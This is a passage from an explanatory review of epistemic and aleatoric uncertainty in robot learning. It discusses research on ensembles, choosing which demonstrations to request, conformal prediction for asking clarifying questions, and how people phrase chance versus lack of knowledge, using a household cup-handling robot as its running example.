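So the owner also needs to know the expected success rate. The confidence phrases that Conlon and colleagues tested gave users something like it, because a robot certain to fail would have reported "very bad" confidence rather than low uncertainty.

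But even with the success rate and both uncertainties, users can't distinguish the shelf failure from the glass mug failure after 200 attempts, because the display would show near-certain failure for both. Demonstrations might fix the mug failure, but they can't fix the shelf failure because the arm is too short. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether *any* policy could do the task with this body, and an assessor that was given results from only one policy has no data on that. For the shelf, someone can find out by measuring the arm.

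### When every model makes the same mistake

So far the estimates have been correct, but an estimate of epistemic uncertainty can also be too low because every model in the ensemble is wrong in the same way. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) illustrates this with artificial data from a known curve. The curve wiggles rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. An ensemble should therefore show epistemic uncertainty on the left and aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

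Regularisation, a standard constraint against fitting overly complicated patterns, led the networks to miss the wiggles on the left. They missed them in much the same way, so their predictions agreed and the epistemic estimate stayed low. The networks modelled their errors as noise, which raised the aleatoric estimate in a region that had almost no noise.

For example, suppose the cup's slip varies by chance with a variance of 1 mm², and every model underestimates the slip by 2 mm. A network that learns its own variance will learn a value near 1 + 2² = 5 mm². The display would then show an aleatoric estimate of 5 mm² and an epistemic estimate of zero, although a better model could remove four fifths of the variance labeled aleatoric.

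Jiménez and colleagues divide a model's expected error into noise, bias (the error that remains after averaging over many training runs) and variance (how much the runs differ). Disagreement within an ensemble can reflect only part of the variance. The members usually share one dataset, so their disagreement doesn't show how much the predictions would change with a different set of demonstrations. Jiménez and colleagues measured the full variance by training ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets, and found that an ordinary ensemble of ten underestimated it.

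The remedy depends on where the bias comes from. If regularisation and a small dataset cause it, more of the same data may well help, even though the epistemic estimate is low. If the model cannot represent the true pattern, the engineer needs a different model, because more of the same data won't help. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes this second case. Given a large training set, both an ensemble and a Gaussian process became highly confident in incorrect answers because their assumptions excluded the true pattern.

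Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty, and checking for bias on data kept out of training. For a robot, that data comes from new attempts. If the assessor predicts 90% success and the robot succeeds only 60% of the time, the assessor is overestimating success even though the models agree.

### More data or different data?

Even when the epistemic estimate is high and correct, the owner has to decide what data to collect. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem in which no amount of ordinary training data eliminates the epistemic uncertainty.

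In a version of the construction with mugs, the robot practises only with ceramic ones and learns nothing from them about glass. Glass mugs either always stay in its grip or always slip out, and both possibilities are equally plausible. The robot's uncertainty about the next glass mug is therefore 1 bit, and all of it is epistemic, because anyone who knew which possibility was true would have no uncertainty. Practising with a million more ceramic mugs would not reduce it, but a single attempt with a glass mug would remove it.

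Young concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on how the data is collected. He therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that needs data from somewhere else. A single number for epistemic uncertainty doesn't show which kind of data is needed, so a user at home may collect more of the same when different data is needed. This is a real risk because the obvious way to teach a robot about cups is to use whichever cups are on the draining board.

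The same problem arises when glass mugs are rare rather than absent. If one cup in 1,000 is glass, the chance that 500 cups collected in the usual way include no glass ones is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. On average, then, 61% of the original uncertainty would remain after those 500 cups, whereas one deliberately chosen glass mug would remove all of it. In another of Young's examples, going from 2 to 32 observations of the usual kind slightly increased epistemic uncertainty about an unfamiliar case, from 0.0115 to 0.0145.

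Young also proves that an ensemble may not reveal the gap. One result concerns models trained across many versions of a problem, some with one answer and some with the other. The best single prediction is a hedge between the two, so every member learns the hedge and they stop disagreeing. In a noisy version of the two-possibility problem, the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. (These figures are in nats, a unit slightly larger than a bit.)

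The other result concerns simple linear models that can fit their training data in many ways. How much these models disagree depends on their random starting weights, and doubling the spread of those weights quadruples the reported variance even though the data are the same. Ensembles used in practice lie between these extremes. In De Jong and colleagues' ImageNet ensemble, the epistemic estimate closely followed the amount of data, which suggests that the worst case is not inevitable.

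People who say that data will reduce epistemic uncertainty may mean only that some data would, not that any data would. Young accepts that this reading avoids the contradiction. But an owner about to record demonstrations still needs to know which ones would help.

### Irreducible with these inputs

The aleatoric label needs a similar qualification. As the moisture sensor illustrated, it holds only for the inputs that the model receives.

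Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, prove how much a new input can help. If $y$ is the outcome, $x$ the existing input and $s$ a new one, then

$$H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, s) = I(y; s \mid x) \ge 0.$$

Entropy can remain even when the true probabilities are known. On average, a new input cannot increase this entropy, and reduces it by exactly the information the input adds about the outcome. Suppose half the cups are wet, and the robot succeeds with 95% of dry cups and 50% of wet ones. Without a moisture sensor, its success rate is 72.5% and the entropy is 0.85 bits. With the sensor, the entropy averages 0.64 bits, so the sensor adds 0.21 bits of information about the outcome.

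The sensor alone doesn't prevent any drops, because the robot still drops half the wet cups until someone teaches it a firmer grip. Uncertainty can sometimes be reduced without new hardware. For example, a system called TRIAGE averages out sensor noise.

Hoarau and colleagues turn the distinction into a rule for classifiers. The software first builds a set of answers designed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. If the set contains only one answer, the software gives it. Otherwise, it compares its estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It requests more labelled examples if the epistemic estimate is at least as large as the aleatoric one, and otherwise requests a new type of input, starting with the cheapest.

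In a test on insect classification, the type of data mattered far more than the number of training examples. A model that used photographs and locations classified 59% of insects correctly after training on 20,000 examples, while a model that used DNA reached 84.5% with 1,000.

Extra inputs can also be useless. Adding microbial culture results to hospital records raised the share of *E. coli* infections a model detected from 2% to 40%, but the share of hypertension cases it detected fell from 30% to 27%. A high aleatoric estimate may justify looking for a new input, but it doesn't identify which one. Hoarau and colleagues also found that rejections blamed on epistemic uncertainty became rarer with more examples, and those blamed on aleatoric uncertainty became rarer with more kinds of input. This supports their rule, but the rule assumes that the two estimates are on the same scale, and the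 main experiments do not compare it with a rule that ignores the type of uncertainty.

A missing input also affects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that for a yes-or-no outcome, a single probability determines both the average and the variance. A model that cannot detect moisture will predict 72.5% for every cup, which is too low for dry cups and too high for wet ones, and gives the wrong variance for both. The hidden moisture therefore causes both systematic error and apparent randomness, so its effect can't be cleanly classified as only one kind of uncertainty.

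Better inputs can make some seemingly random outcomes more predictable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. But *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that no model can predict when a radioactive atom will decay. Very few kitchen accidents are unpredictable in this way. Most of what a household robot reports as chance comes from things that could be measured but haven't been, so the owner needs to know whether measuring them would cost more than replacing the broken cups.

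### Definitions that contradict each other

Researchers do not agree on what "epistemic uncertainty" means. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) collect the published definitions in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* and show that they conflict in very simple cases. Suppose training has left only two plausible models of how a robot handles glass mugs: in one it always drops them, and in the other it never does. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it depends on how many plausible models remain, it is close to zero, because there are only two. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar mugs the robot has seen.

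Disagreement is the more useful notion for the owner here, because one attempt would settle the matter. But a display that said only "epistemic uncertainty: low" would be correct by one published definition and would discourage the owner from making that attempt.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. When someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data they collect. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line could avoid it, while others call it epistemic because a curve could. The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, whom Kirchhof and colleagues cite, conclude that the labels are a way for modellers to say which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

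Kirchhof and colleagues, who write about chatbots, also argue that *underspecification* fits neither category well. Users often leave necessary details out of their questions. For example, someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may not say in which country. More training cannot supply the missing detail, because only the user knows it, but the chatbot can get it by asking the user one question.

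Robots that follow verbal instructions have the same problem. If a kitchen has two cupboards and the owner says "put the cup away", the robot may hesitate between them after any number of demonstrations. An assessor could attribute this to chance, because the same instruction has had different correct answers. The owner would then see the uncertainty reported as irreducible, even though a short reply specifying the cupboard could remove it. Ambiguous instructions should therefore have a separate message, because they need a different remedy.

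### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would replace the two-way division. They think researchers use the two words for too many things, including how unsure a model is, how much more data would change that, how well the model performs and how much the data vary. Their alternative starts with a decision and how bad it would be to get it wrong.

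Let $z$ be the unknown fact, $a$ an action and $\ell(a,z)$ the resulting loss. With beliefs $p_n$ after $n$ observations, the decision-maker picks the action $a_n^*$ with the lowest expected loss, and that loss is the measure of uncertainty:

$$h[p_n] = \mathbb{E}_{p_n(z)}\big[\ell(a_n^*, z)\big].$$

$h$ is the variance when the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error. It is the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome. The variance and entropy formulas therefore apply to two different decision problems, and an owner's decision about a mug is different from both.

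The reducible part is then the expected fall in $h$ from a particular plan for gathering data. For a plan $d$ that yields $m$ new observations,

$$\text{expected reduction}(d, m) = h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}_{d}\big[h[p_{n+m}]\big].$$

Suppose the owner loses 10 points if the mug breaks and 3 points for putting it away by hand. The five models' success rates average 0.5, so handing the mug to the robot has an expected loss of 5, and the owner puts it away by hand and loses 3. If enough trials with a cheap spare then reveal the true success rate, the owner will hand the mug over when the rate is 0.9, for an expected loss of 1. At 0.7 the two options tie, and at lower rates the owner still puts the mug away by hand and loses 3. The average loss becomes (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1)/5 = 2.6, so the trials would reduce the uncertainty by 0.4 points.

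In Young's construction, no number of trials with ceramic mugs would help. Trials with glass mugs wouldn't help either if the owner lost only half a point by putting a mug away by hand, because the owner would then never give one to the robot. The models would still disagree just as much, but resolving the disagreement would have no value.

This calculation still concerns what the owner knows about a fixed robot. We can apply it to teaching by letting $z$ be the grip that would hold the mug and $a$ the grip the robot chooses, with demonstrations as the new data. The expected reduction in loss is then much closer to what Lee wanted to report. But it is still calculated from the model's own beliefs, so a robot that is confident in a bad grip would report almost no loss to reduce. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on measuring performance separately, against something outside the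 model.

They also found that mutual information, the epistemic term in the entropy formula, was often a poor estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall in simple problems where they could compute the right answer. Yet selecting training examples by mutual information produced better models than selecting them by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to estimate the long-run fall better in those experiments. They suggest this is because mutual information tracks what the model will learn from the *next* observation. If that carries over to robots, an epistemic score is a better guide to which mug to demonstrate next than to how good the robot could become.

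### What remains of the distinction

None of these critics has shown that the distinction is useless. Hüllermeier and Waegeman respond by holding the setting fixed, meaning the inputs, the possible outputs, the range of models and the process that generates the data. If that range includes a good enough model and the learning method is sound, more data will bring the learner closer to the best model, and the uncertainty that remains counts as chance in that setting. Kirchhof and colleagues agree that the terms are still valuable during training, particularly for choosing which examples to label. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a companion to their paper, recommends keeping the terms and saying exactly what they mean each time.

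That seems right for robots, and it is enough to make the labels useful. Someone can test the claim "More demonstrations with glass mugs, using the present camera, should make the policy less uncertain about how to grip them," but can't test "This uncertainty is reducible." Lee's inference requires the more specific claim, a success rate, and some evidence that reducing the policy's uncertainty will also reduce the number of broken mugs.

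The table applies this to the cup robot. It lists the assessor's estimates of the probability of success. Unless an entry notes otherwise, it shows what a good assessor should report. The assessor cannot distinguish the cases in the second and third rows, but only one of them calls for teaching.

| Why the robot fails | Expected success | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate | What could help |
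|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has never handled a glass mug | Around 50%, for want of evidence | High, if the network can tell glass from ceramic | Unreliable, since no attempts support it | Demonstrations with glass mugs, then trials to check |
| It has tried glass mugs often and has a bad grip | Low | Low | Low | Demonstrations of a better grip |
| Its arm cannot reach the shelf | Near zero | Low | Low | A longer arm or a lower shelf |
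| It cannot detect that a cup is wet | Middling | Low | High | A towel, or a moisture sensor followed by demonstrations with wet cups |
| All the models share a mistake | Possibly far too high | Low | Sometimes inflated | Fresh trials to expose the mistake, then more varied data or a different model |
| The instruction could mean either cupboard | Middling | Low, if such instructions are familiar | High | A question to the owner |

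## What happens when robots treat the kinds of uncertainty differently?

A robot's software can act on its uncertainty without showing it to anyone. It can choose which demonstrations to request, decide whether to ask a question or hand over control, and adjust its movements during a task. If different kinds of uncertainty need different remedies, software that matches the remedy to the kind should do better than software that does not.

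### Choosing which demonstrations to request

Suppose the cup robot's owner has time to record ten demonstrations. Recording more with dry mugs would be a waste, but the owner may not know what would be more useful. Römer and colleagues designed a procedure called SAVE to choose which demonstrations to record. It uses their ensemble score, *velocity-field disagreement* (VFD), here computed from two copies of a policy.

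SAVE needs only the first camera view of each scene that the robot might face, so the robot doesn't have to attempt anything. The software scores every scene and averages the scores within each task. It then draws tasks at random, choosing task $k$ with probability

$$w_k = \frac{U_k^{\tau}}{\sum_j U_j^{\tau}},$$

where $U_k$ is the task's average score and $\tau$ sets how strongly the draw favours uncertain tasks. If glass mugs average 0.4 and plates 0.2, glass mugs come up twice as often with $\tau = 1$ and four times as often with $\tau = 2$. For each task drawn, a person gives a demonstration from the scene with the highest score. Both copies of the policy then train on a mix of old and new data, which helps them retain earlier tasks, and the next round begins.

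The scores don't change until the copies retrain, so always picking the most uncertain task, though simpler, could give a whole batch of demonstrations to a task that needed only one.

Römer and colleagues tested SAVE on ten long household tasks in simulation, three of which were already in the policies' training data. They ran fifteen rounds of five demonstrations each and averaged success over the last three rounds. The FastWAM policy succeeded 74.8% of the time with SAVE, 64.8% with random requests, and 63.9% with requests for the most visually varied scenes. For the X-VLA policy, the rates were 52.9%, 45.1% and 49.0%.

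Keller and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to put a bowl on a plate, stack a bowl on three others, and shut a Lego brick in a drawer. After 150 demonstrations, SAVE's average success rate was 47%, with partial credit for completed stages, while the best alternative reached 39%. The alternatives needed at least 30 more demonstrations to match SAVE's success rates, and in some cases never matched them. Keller and colleagues report that SAVE needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

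Most of the benefit came from choosing the right task. In one simulated test, sampling tasks by uncertainty rather than evenly added 11.1 percentage points to the success rate. Picking the most uncertain scene within a task, rather than a random one, added 3.4 points.

Keller and colleagues repeated the simulated test with SmolVLA, replacing VFD with their unfamiliarity score, which needs only one policy. After 75 requests, random selection had reached 54.7%, VFD 61.9% and the better of two versions of their score 65.7%. Each method had only three training runs, so the gap between VFD and their score could be due to chance. Their score more clearly saves computation, using about one minute of GPU time per round compared with 44 for VFD.

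The rerun also exposed a weakness in the comparison with random selection. SAVE's rules allow requests for demonstrations that the policy already has, a mistake that an owner choosing by hand would rarely make. Random selection made about 29 such requests out of 75, VFD about 6, and the unfamiliarity score none. The policy using random selection therefore received only 46 new demonstrations, and Keller and colleagues accept that their results can't separate the benefit of choosing well from that of avoiding repeats.

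An even simpler rule might work as well. Keller and colleagues scored each task only by how many demonstrations it already had. This score's rank correlation with failure was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the better version of their unfamiliarity score and 0.75 for VFD. Neither team tested requesting demonstrations for whichever task has the fewest, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty estimates add when someone has a list of tasks and the number of demonstrations for each. The estimates would be more useful for something that isn't on the list, like the glass mug.

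### Estimating uncertainty through many steps

Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, also work from a single policy. They apply a Laplace approximation to the weights in its last layer, then calculate how much plausible variation in those weights would change the action. An earlier method, BayesDiff, is similar but treats the weights' effect at each refinement step as independent of the other steps.

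To see why that matters, suppose a flow-based policy refines an action in $T$ steps of size $1/T$, and uncertainty about the weights gives the direction of each step a variance of $\sigma^2$. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the variance of the finished action would be

$$T \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{T^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

But the policy uses the same weights at every step. In the simplest case, the error is the same each time, so the errors add up to a variance of

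$$\left(T \cdot \frac{\sigma}{T}\right)^2 = \sigma^2.$$

With ten steps, BayesDiff would report a tenth of the correct uncertainty. More steps make the action more accurate but drive the reported uncertainty towards zero. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove a general version of this result, and their method tracks the dependence between steps. On three simulated tasks, it recovered the variance of a large reference sample to within 0.2%, while BayesDiff recovered between 6% and 23% of it.

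The gain in choosing demonstrations was smaller. In a simulated test like SAVE's, but with all the demonstrations chosen at once, the better of their two versions beat random selection by an average of 3.5 percentage points over budgets of 25 to 250 demonstrations. A two-policy VFD ensemble gained less, and their other version, which uses a linear approximation, barely helped.

The better version also had access to the policy's internal representation of the images and instruction. Several older estimators did nearly as well when Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave them the same information, so the information an estimator receives may matter as much as how carefully it calculates uncertainty.

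That extra information also made the epistemic score rise when instructions were vaguer. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found this in a test with ten tabletop tasks, where they made the instructions vaguer but kept the camera images the same. They count the rise as an improvement, because a robot should be less sure what to do with a vague instruction. But it could mislead someone deciding what to teach, because the robot could request practice when it needs only a clearer instruction.

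### Which failures did training remove?

Choosing demonstrations by epistemic uncertainty gave better results, which fits Lee's claim. But a user would rely on a more specific prediction, that training will remove the failures a robot labels epistemic and leave those it labels aleatoric. To test this, researchers would have to label the failures before training the robot, then check which ones remained. None of these papers does that. The selection experiments report average success, and the methods they test don't sort failures into the two kinds.

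*SEVI* (2026) supports one step of the claim, that the epistemic estimate responds to relevant training data. The experiment used a real robot that sometimes got stuck between neighbouring ports while inserting a USB plug. The estimate was measured on the same 50 recorded attempts leading up to the stuck position, while only the amount of training data covering that region varied. It fell consistently as coverage increased. Because the recordings were fixed, the experiment can't show whether the robot got stuck less often.

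An experiment by Keller and colleagues comes closer, although they designed it to learn when a robot should hand a task to a more capable policy. They gave a second policy of the same design broader training and ran both policies from the same starting scenes. The difference between the two success rates in each scene roughly measures how much the broader training would help there.

In one version, both policies learned from the same demonstrations, but the second also trained on altered copies of them. The extra training raised success from 0% to 50% when the wrist camera was black, and from 13% to 58% when the instruction was worded very differently. Moving the main camera hurt both policies, and the extra training helped little. When something hid the target object, the second policy's success rate was 9 points lower than the first's.

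Keller and colleagues then ranked the scenes within each task by uncertainty and checked how well the ranking matched these gains. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the best order in hindsight, one version of their unfamiliarity score reached 0.46 and VFD reached 0.40, so high epistemic uncertainty gave some indication of where training would help. But the conditions were favourable, because the second policy had been trained with the same types of alteration. With the benchmark's ordinary starting scenes, which differ little within a task, no uncertainty score exceeded 0.11.

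Ranking all the tasks together does allow a comparison between the two kinds of uncertainty in the ordinary scenes. Both versions of the unfamiliarity score reached about 0.5, while three measures that mostly reflect aleatoric variation ranged from −0.13 to 0.29. This is modest evidence that the distinction matters, though simply counting demonstrations did just as well.

These results fit less well with the other half of the claim, that training leaves aleatoric failures in place. At first, SmolVLA almost always failed the seven tasks for which it had no demonstrations. After ten rounds of random requests, it sometimes succeeded at them, and the share of variation in outcomes that came from differences between repeated attempts from the same start rose from about a fifth to 44%. Training had turned near-certain failures into ones that happened only some of the time, which look like chance.

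More training would probably remove many of those too. A policy trained on all the available demonstrations succeeded about 80% of the time from the same scenes, compared with about 50% for the partly trained one. If a robot attributed more of its failures to chance after a successful week of teaching, its owner might stop teaching it too soon.

### Choosing what kind of help to request

A robot that doesn't know what its owner wants needs clarification rather than demonstrations. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous instructions from *incapability*, where none of the actions a policy proposes would accomplish the task. Its system, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, asks a question when the instruction is ambiguous and requests corrective training when the policy is incapable.

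The system first draws ten possible sequences of actions from the policy. For each one, a network called a *world model* predicts what the robot's cameras would show. A general-purpose vision-language model describes the predicted results in words, and the system merges duplicates, leaving options such as "cup in the left bin". It then adds "none of the above", and the vision-language model estimates how likely each option is to be what the user wants.

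These probabilities are often overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, which turns them into a set of options that contains the right ones at a chosen rate, here 85%. They first labelled every acceptable option in 80 example situations. The score for each example is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to any acceptable option at any stage of the task. The 69th smallest score becomes the cutoff $\hat q$, because 85% of 81 is 68.85, which rounds up to 69. When the robot is working, its set contains every option with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$.

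The number is 81 because the new situation is ranked with the 80 examples. If it comes from the same source as they do, its score is equally likely to take any of the 81 places. The score therefore has at least a 69 in 81 chance, or 85%, of being no higher than the cutoff, and when it is, the set contains every acceptable option.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.65, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.35. The robot would respond to three sets of probabilities as follows.

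| Left bin | Right bin | None of the above | Options in the set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Left bin | Put the cup in the left bin |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Both bins | Ask which bin |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | None of the above | Request corrective training |

In the last case, a person takes over the arm and corrects its movements. A small additional network learns the difference between the person's movements and the policy's, and later adds that difference when it seems needed.

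Yuan and colleagues measured the share of each attempt that required a person's intervention. When a real arm put a cup into one of two bins, the rate was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when a person watched the robot and intervened at will, and 0.16 when the robot requested help whenever an ensemble of policies disagreed. For inserting a table leg into one of two holes, the rates were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.26, respectively. The ensemble method probably requested more help because its policies can propose different movements that would all work.

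The rates count each question as one time step of the robot's movement, which probably understates the effort of reading and answering it. They also leave out the effort of watching the robot, which makes the method that depends on watching look better. Yuan and colleagues mention no recruited participants and do not say who played the user, so the figures are weak evidence of how much work the system would save an ordinary owner.

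The table shows success on the cup task, with each figure based on 20 attempts. The "unadjusted" system chooses among the same kinds of options but accepts the vision-language model's choice without adjustment.

| System | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Unadjusted choice of action | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Conformal prediction and questions | 0.85 | 0.65 |
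| The same, after corrective training | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Questions added three successes in 20 when the instructions were ambiguous and one when they were clear, as one would hope. Training then added three more with ambiguous instructions and one more with clear ones. The numbers are small, and the test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the results don't show how the cutoff would perform with new wording.

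Training made the robot more capable, but its remaining failures came without warning. Before training, it correctly asked for help in 6 of the 40 attempts and carried out an action that failed in 3. After training, it never asked for help, and the number of failed actions rose to 6.

This system would not work for the cup robot's top shelf. Every imagined attempt to reach the shelf would fail, so the robot would request corrective training, but the person who took over would find that the arm was too short.

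A robot can also choose a form of help without identifying the cause of its uncertainty. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) estimates how much uncertainty about the robot's movements would remain after each form of help, and gives less weight to forms that demand more work. If the possible movements fall into two clear groups, the robot asks the user to choose between them, because that choice removes most of the uncertainty. If the movements are widely scattered, it may ask the user to steer.

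This approach uses only total uncertainty, so it may get a cup put away tonight without helping the owner decide what to teach.

Sometimes the teacher causes the uncertainty, for example by mixing two grips in the demonstrations. Celemin and Kober (2023), in *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback*, built a learner that tracks such ambiguity separately from missing knowledge and uses both to decide when to request input. They classify the ambiguity as aleatoric and the missing knowledge as epistemic.

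Their method learned faster than others from highly ambiguous teachers, and they report that its components also made learning more efficient in a user study. The owner could remove the ambiguity by settling on one grip, but more conflicting demonstrations would not reduce it.

### Correcting course during a task

A robot that is already lifting a cup can't wait for new demonstrations, but it can stop or change how it moves. Römer and colleagues tested VFD as an alarm for impending failure. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed and successful attempts, was 72%, 8 points higher than the next-best method's. It raised no alarm in 81% of the successful attempts, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that look for unfamiliar observations. Fewer false alarms are useful to an owner, who would soon tire of a robot that stopped for every new colour of mug. However, VFD's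 scores of 72% and 81% imply that it missed more than a third of the failures.

*Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (Willibald and Lee, 2025) describes a system that uses both kinds of uncertainty to decide when to raise an alarm. The system learns from demonstrations what forces and positions to expect at each stage of a task. Its confidence that something has gone wrong depends on how much training data it has for the situation, and the type of problem helps determine how the robot recovers.

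*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) directly compares separate responses to the two kinds of uncertainty with a combined response. A simulated arm had to lift a cube when its sensors were noisy, when the cube was twice its usual weight, or when both were true. One detector measures how far the current sensor readings are from normal, which Kumar and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty. For the epistemic score, five networks predict how the readings should change after each movement, and the score is the gap between their average prediction and the actual change.

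When the aleatoric score passes a threshold, the software replaces the sensor reading with the average of five new ones. When the epistemic score passes its own threshold, the software reduces the robot's movements by 30%. The combined version uses the same detectors but applies both remedies whenever either score is too high. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 1,000 attempts that succeeded.

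| Response | No disturbance | Noisy sensors | Heavier cube | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Always average the readings | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Always reduce movements | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Combined | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Separate | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

When both disturbances were present, the robot succeeded 80.4% of the time with separate responses and 59.4% with the combined response. The wrong remedy sometimes lowered success. With the heavier cube, the combined response did slightly worse than leaving the robot alone, and reducing the movements of a robot with noisy sensors lowered its success rate from 63.8% to 58.4%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss with the heavier cube partly to averaging, which introduced errors into accurate readings. Another way of cleaning up the readings might avoid these errors,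 which would narrow the gap between separate and combined responses.

The noise removal works only in a simulator, where the exact state of the scene is available. The software can add fresh random noise five times and average the results, which cuts the variance of the noise to a fifth. A real sensor can't take five independent readings of the same instant, and averaging would not correct a sensor that always reads too high. Kumar and colleagues suggest using standard filters on real robots, but they did not test those filters in their arm experiments.

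Their labels would also confuse anyone who had learned the terms elsewhere. Distance from familiar readings is close to what Keller and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty, but here it counts as aleatoric. A robot that applied the same rule to camera images might respond to its first glass mug by cleaning up an image that was already clear, and then drop the mug. The experiment avoided this problem because it used only disturbances that the two detectors were designed to find. The results are good evidence for matching remedies to causes when the possible causes are known in advance, but neither remedy involved training, so the experiment doesn't test whether the labels predict what a robot can learn.

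## Do people distinguish lack of knowledge from chance in everyday judgement?

Even if a robot reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately, as Lee proposed, its owner has to interpret the report. Owners will already have some sense of the difference between not knowing a fact and leaving something to luck, which psychologists have studied, mostly without mentioning machines. This everyday sense resembles the technical distinction but differs from it on whether more examples would help, which is what the owner of a cup robot most needs to know.

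### Two dimensions of uncertainty

*Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) introduces its account with Barack Obama's 2011 decision to raid a compound in Pakistan without being sure that Osama bin Laden was inside. Obama later called that question "a 55/45 situation". He also worried that the raid might fail through bad luck. Bin Laden either was in the compound or wasn't, so Obama's uncertainty about that was mainly epistemic. The same raid might have succeeded one night and failed the next, so the uncertainty about its success was mainly aleatoric (psychologists usually write "aleatory").

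When people see uncertainty as epistemic, or due to lack of knowledge, they think about a single case, ask whether something is true and attribute their doubt to missing information or expertise. When they see it as aleatoric, or due to chance, they think about a class of similar cases and ask how often each outcome occurs. Fox and Ülkümen treat these as two separate dimensions, so a person can see the same event as high on both. For example, a football fan might think that studying the teams helps to predict a match and also that luck often decides it. The account describes how people perceive events, so another fan might see the same match differently.

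Even young children seem to make the distinction. In an experiment that Fox and Ülkümen describe, children aged four to six put out trays to catch a block that would come through an orange or a green door, depending on its colour. Most children put a tray under each door if the experimenter had not yet drawn the block from a bag. If the experimenter had drawn it but kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one door, although they knew no more about its colour.

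Fox, Ülkümen and others later developed the Epistemic-Aleatory Rating Scale, a questionnaire of ten statements. People rate from 1 to 7 how well each statement describes an event, for example that the event "is in principle knowable in advance" or "has an element of randomness".

### "80% sure" and "an 80% chance"

English has different phrases for lack of knowledge and for chance. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) first examined 965 statements from the *New York Times* in 2008 and 2009. Of these, 361 used "sure", "confident" or "certain", and 604 used words such as "chance", "likely" or "probability". Speakers used the chance words 69% of the time when they had no control over the event, but 27% of the time when they could bring it about. They also used them more for future events (71%) than for past ones (45%).

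In another study, 154 students considered events such as getting good grades that semester or the existence of intelligent life on other planets. They chose whether "I am __% sure" or "I think there is an __% chance" sounded more natural, then filled in the number. The effects were small, with "sure" about 3 percentage points more common for each extra point on the epistemic part of the rating scale and about 2 percentage points less common for each extra point on the aleatoric part. The students' numbers averaged 75% with "sure" and 53% with "chance", so "sure" partly signals that the speaker expects the event to happen.

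Listeners notice the difference too. Ülkümen and colleagues showed 128 students pairs of statements, such as one poker player who is "70% sure" of winning a tournament and another who thinks there is "a 70% chance". For this pair, the students decided which player was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of everyone in the tournament. The 105 students in the main analysis matched an average of 7.8 out of 10 items as predicted, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

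The wording can also change how people weigh evidence. Another 299 students estimated whether a friend called Tom had worn a cap to a lecture the day before. They read how strong an impression they had of seeing the cap and how often Tom wore one. Their answers depended more on the impression when they completed "I am __% sure", and more on Tom's habits when they completed "I'd say there is a __% chance". Each effect explained only 3% or 4% of the variation in the answers.

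A robot could use these phrases, saying "I'm 50% sure I can carry this" about the glass mug and "There's a 50% chance I'll drop this" about a wet cup. But the cue is weak, and listeners also tend to think that someone who says "sure" has more control over the outcome. All the speakers in these studies were people, and Ülkümen and colleagues deliberately left statements by machines out of the newspaper sample.

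### Stronger opinions about knowable things

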